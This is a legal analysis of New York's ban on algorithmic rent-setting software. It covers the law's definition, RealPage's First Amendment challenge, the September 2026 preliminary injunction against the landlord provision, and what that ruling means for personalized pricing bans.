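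1. It collects rents, supply levels, or the dates on which leases end or renew from at least two owners or managers of rental homes that don't belong to the same company.
2. It analyzes that information by computation, which includes using it to train an algorithm.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to an owner or manager.

The law doesn't cover a website that publishes average rents for each neighborhood, because the site completes only the first two steps. It also doesn't cover a program that a landlord runs only on data from its own buildings. Products that calculate rent or income limits for rent-regulated or affordable housing are exempt too.

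None of the steps depends on whether the data are confidential. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) concludes that even publicly available, historical rents could, in theory, put a product within the law. A landlord would have a weak argument that software reading a listings website collects data from the website and not "from" other landlords, because competitors supplied the listings and the law doesn't require them to send data directly to the software company. The law also covers "historical or contemporaneous" prices with no age limit, so it treats a rent from 2015 the same as one from last week.

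| Software that recommends rents using | RealPage's federal settlement | Connecticut, if limited to nonpublic data | New York, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own records only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Competitors' advertised rents | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A model trained on competitors' confidential leases from two years ago | Allowed, with limits | Probably banned | Banned |
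| Competitors' current confidential leases | Banned | Banned | Banned |

RealPage could therefore comply fully with the federal settlement and still sell a product that New York landlords may not use.

The law may apply to homemade tools. Its definition includes software that works "with human assistance" and doesn't require AI, although HSF Kramer describes the law as a ban on AI-driven programs. Suppose the owner of a three-family house in Albany copies five rents from a listings site into a spreadsheet, and a formula suggests a rent 2 percent below their average. The spreadsheet has processed competitors' prices and produced a recommendation. Nothing in the text clearly excludes this owner, though the legislature probably wasn't thinking of her.

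Section 340-b contains two prohibitions. Subdivision 2 prohibits anyone from knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete, "including by operating or licensing" software with a coordinating function. Subdivision 3 treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets a rent or other lease term based on such software's recommendation.

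Subdivision 3 removes the need to prove that competitors agreed, which is the hardest part of an ordinary price-fixing case. The attorney general would have to prove only that a landlord used the software's recommendation and knew or recklessly ignored what the software did. The landlord could break the law even if no other landlord in the city used the same product.

A law written this way spares investigators from having to find out which confidential records went into a company's model, and it covers the risk that one program will use public prices to keep competitors' prices aligned. The drawback is that it also covers landlords who are trying to undercut their neighbors. Violations carry the penalties of New York's antitrust law, as Rosen (2025) told landlords in *Algorithmic Pricing*. That law allows criminal prosecution and lets people harmed by a violation sue for three times their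 loss, whereas the Disclosure Act's maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

### RealPage's lawsuit

RealPage sued Attorney General James on November 26, 2025, two days after it settled with the Justice Department. The company called New York's law "a sweeping and unconstitutional ban on lawful speech", according to Jacobin's *AI Price-Fixing Is Protected by . . . the First Amendment?* (2025). Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports that RealPage accused the state of suppressing lawful advice and analysis, discriminating by viewpoint, and threatening severe penalties without evidence that the law was needed.

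The company also said in its complaint that its software doesn't use competitors' nonpublic data, Common Dreams reported. If so, New York was punishing landlords for following advice based on public information.

RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argued that the law would fail under either strict or intermediate scrutiny. In an earlier suit against Berkeley, California, over the city's own ban, RealPage had distinguished its recommendations from commercial speech, which gets less protection. But according to the Open Markets Institute, it had also acknowledged in that suit that preventing collusion and limiting rent increases are compelling government interests. That made it hard for RealPage to argue that New York had no good reason to act, and its better argument was that the law covered too much.

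On January 9, 2026, James asked the court to dismiss the suit. The state argued that section 340-b is an antitrust law and regulates what landlords do, not what anyone says. James argued that RealPage was trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech (May, 2026, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*). RealPage answered that the state could not escape the First Amendment by calling the law "antitrust" (Vickers, 2026, *RealPage says 'antitrust' label can't block NY rent-setting law challenge*).

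Each side has a point. Subdivision 3 bars landlords from setting rents in a certain way, which is conduct. It doesn't restrict what RealPage can tell them. Competitors also use words to fix prices, and the First Amendment has never protected that.

The law doesn't forbid any particular rent. A manager may read the listings and decide to charge $2,400, but she breaks the law if she charges $2,400 because software analyzed the same listings and recommended it. Under ordinary price-fixing law, the same price can also be legal or illegal depending on whether competitors had an agreement, but subdivision 3 doesn't require an actual agreement.

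### The ruling of September 29, 2026

Judge Valerie Caproni, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, granted a preliminary injunction against the provision on landlords. She held that RealPage's recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. She also found that RealPage was likely to show that the provision fails intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goals. The fullest public account of the decision is an article on personalized pricing laws by Devlin (2026), a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

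Neither side got the test it wanted. Unlike an advertisement, RealPage's recommendations don't propose a sale. But the Supreme Court has also described commercial speech as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience, and the pricing advice RealPage sells to landlords fits that description well.

Devlin reports Caproni's conclusion about the fit but not which features of the law led to it. Judging from the text, the most likely problem is that the provision covers landlords who are not colluding. If New York wanted to stop landlords from coordinating rents, it could have limited the ban to confidential data, as Connecticut's 2025 proposal did, or required proof of an agreement or coercion, as California does. Instead, it banned a landlord from following software that reads public listings, even if the landlord is the product's only customer.

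In a law review note on RealPage, McQuade (2025) had supported legislation but advised lawmakers to decide how much data-sharing is acceptable and to avoid stifling useful technology. New York's law does not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable data-sharing.

Caproni called her decision a "close call" and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to prevail, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has a respectable case, because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require it to choose the narrowest possible law. A ban limited to confidential data would also be harder to enforce, because neither tenants nor most landlords can see which data a company used to train its model.

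New York City won a comparable housing case in July 2026, when the Second Circuit upheld its restrictions on brokers' fees. The court found that the city had shown that the fees harm affordability and mobility and that its law helps (Pullano, 2026, *Landlords lose appeal challenging NYC broker fee ban*). The state could try to make a similar showing with the research on rents. That research supports the claim that coordination costs tenants money, but it doesn't show that software limited to public data causes the same harm, so the law is hardest to defend when applied to that software.

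### What remains in force

The injunction leaves the rest of section 340-b in force, including subdivision 2, but it is less clear how much that subdivision now prohibits. The state could argue that licensing software with a coordinating function itself helps landlords agree not to compete. RealPage could reply that an agreement must exist before anyone can facilitate it, and that only the blocked provision treated a landlord's use of software as an agreement. RealPage's reading fits the words "facilitate an agreement" better, and under it the attorney general would again need evidence that landlords had actually agreed.

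The attorney general can also still bring ordinary price-fixing cases, which don't depend on section 340-b. The injunction restrains her but not tenants, so a tenant might still rely on subdivision 3 in a private lawsuit, though the landlord could raise the same free-speech defense.

James has asked the court to reconsider and vacate the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage urged the court to keep the injunction, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. As of early December 2026, there is no known decision on James's request and no known appeal. The injunction lasts only while the case continues, so Caproni could still uphold the provision after seeing more evidence.

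### Why the Disclosure Act survived in the same court

A year earlier, Judge Rakoff had upheld the Disclosure Act in the same courthouse. Neither judge was bound by the other's ruling, but the two rulings are consistent because the laws affect speech differently. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* explains that Rakoff applied the lenient Zauderer test because the Disclosure Act requires a disclosure and doesn't restrict commercial speech.

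| | Disclosure Act | Rent law, subdivision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law does | Makes sellers state a fact about their price | Bars landlords from acting on software's advice |
| May the business keep using the software? | Yes, with the notice | No |
| First Amendment test | Zauderer test | Intermediate scrutiny |
| What the state had to show | A reasonable link to informing shoppers | A reasonable fit between the ban and its goals |
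| Result | Rakoff dismissed the challenge | Caproni blocked the provision while the case continues |

Subdivision 3 affects RealPage's business much as a law barring clients from buying anything a financial adviser recommended would affect advisers. They could still give advice, but nobody would have a reason to pay for it. By contrast, a law requiring advisers to tell clients that they earn a commission on the funds they recommend would give clients more information and still let advisers recommend the funds.

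The choice of test also affects what happens to a law that covers too much. The Disclosure Act applies to harmless discounts as well as hidden surcharges, and Rakoff didn't require New York to separate them. A retailer covered unnecessarily has to add a line of text, whereas a landlord covered unnecessarily by the rent law can't use software that may have done no harm.

New York could probably reduce its legal risk by requiring landlords to tell applicants that software used other landlords' data to recommend the rent. But that would help tenants less than an effective ban, because applicants couldn't easily avoid the software if every building in the neighborhood used it.

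### Bans on personalized pricing

Devlin expects the RealPage ruling to cause trouble for personalized pricing laws such as New York's One Fair Price Act, especially those that restrict the companies supplying price recommendations or the businesses that act on them. The concern is reasonable because the New York bill applies only when an algorithm at least partly sets a price, and it would make software suppliers liable if they recklessly disregarded a client's violations. If a consulting firm's software told a store to charge one customer $12 and another $10, the store could argue that the state was punishing it for following advice.

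The state would have a stronger argument for the One Fair Price Act than it had in the rent case, because the act prohibits the outcome itself, which is two customers paying different prices for the same product because of their data. Subdivision 3 does not make any rent illegal and restricts only how landlords set it.

The Supreme Court made a related distinction in *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017). It treated a New York law on credit card surcharges as a regulation of speech because the law governed how stores described their prices. The Court contrasted that law with an ordinary price regulation, which limits what a store may collect and affects speech only incidentally. A ban on charging different customers different prices is much closer to an ordinary price regulation.

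Many personalized prices also involve no advice in the usual sense. RealPage sends a recommendation to a manager, who decides whether to follow it. When a retailer's own software calculates a price and shows it to a shopper, nobody at the company receives a recommendation. The retailer would have to argue that the software's internal calculation is protected speech, which goes well beyond what Caproni reportedly held.

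Other parts of the New York bill are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Its limits on collecting and selling personal data could conflict with *Sorrell*, in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects the sale and use of data for marketing. The bill's ban on advertising personalized prices should survive if its ban on charging them does, because the First Amendment doesn't protect advertisements for illegal sales.

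If a court applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on personalized pricing, the state would have less evidence to defend it than it has on rents. Economists have estimated what coordinated rents cost tenants, but nobody has a comparable figure for personalized prices in stores, and some shoppers benefit from them. But the discounts that the One Fair Price Act allows would help the state argue that the ban targets the harm rather than every use of data.

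New Jersey's ban on personalized prices applies even when no algorithm is involved, so a seller there would struggle to argue that the state had singled out an algorithm's advice. If Hochul negotiates changes to the New York bill before signing it, removing "algorithm" from its definition would broaden the ban but could also make it easier to defend.
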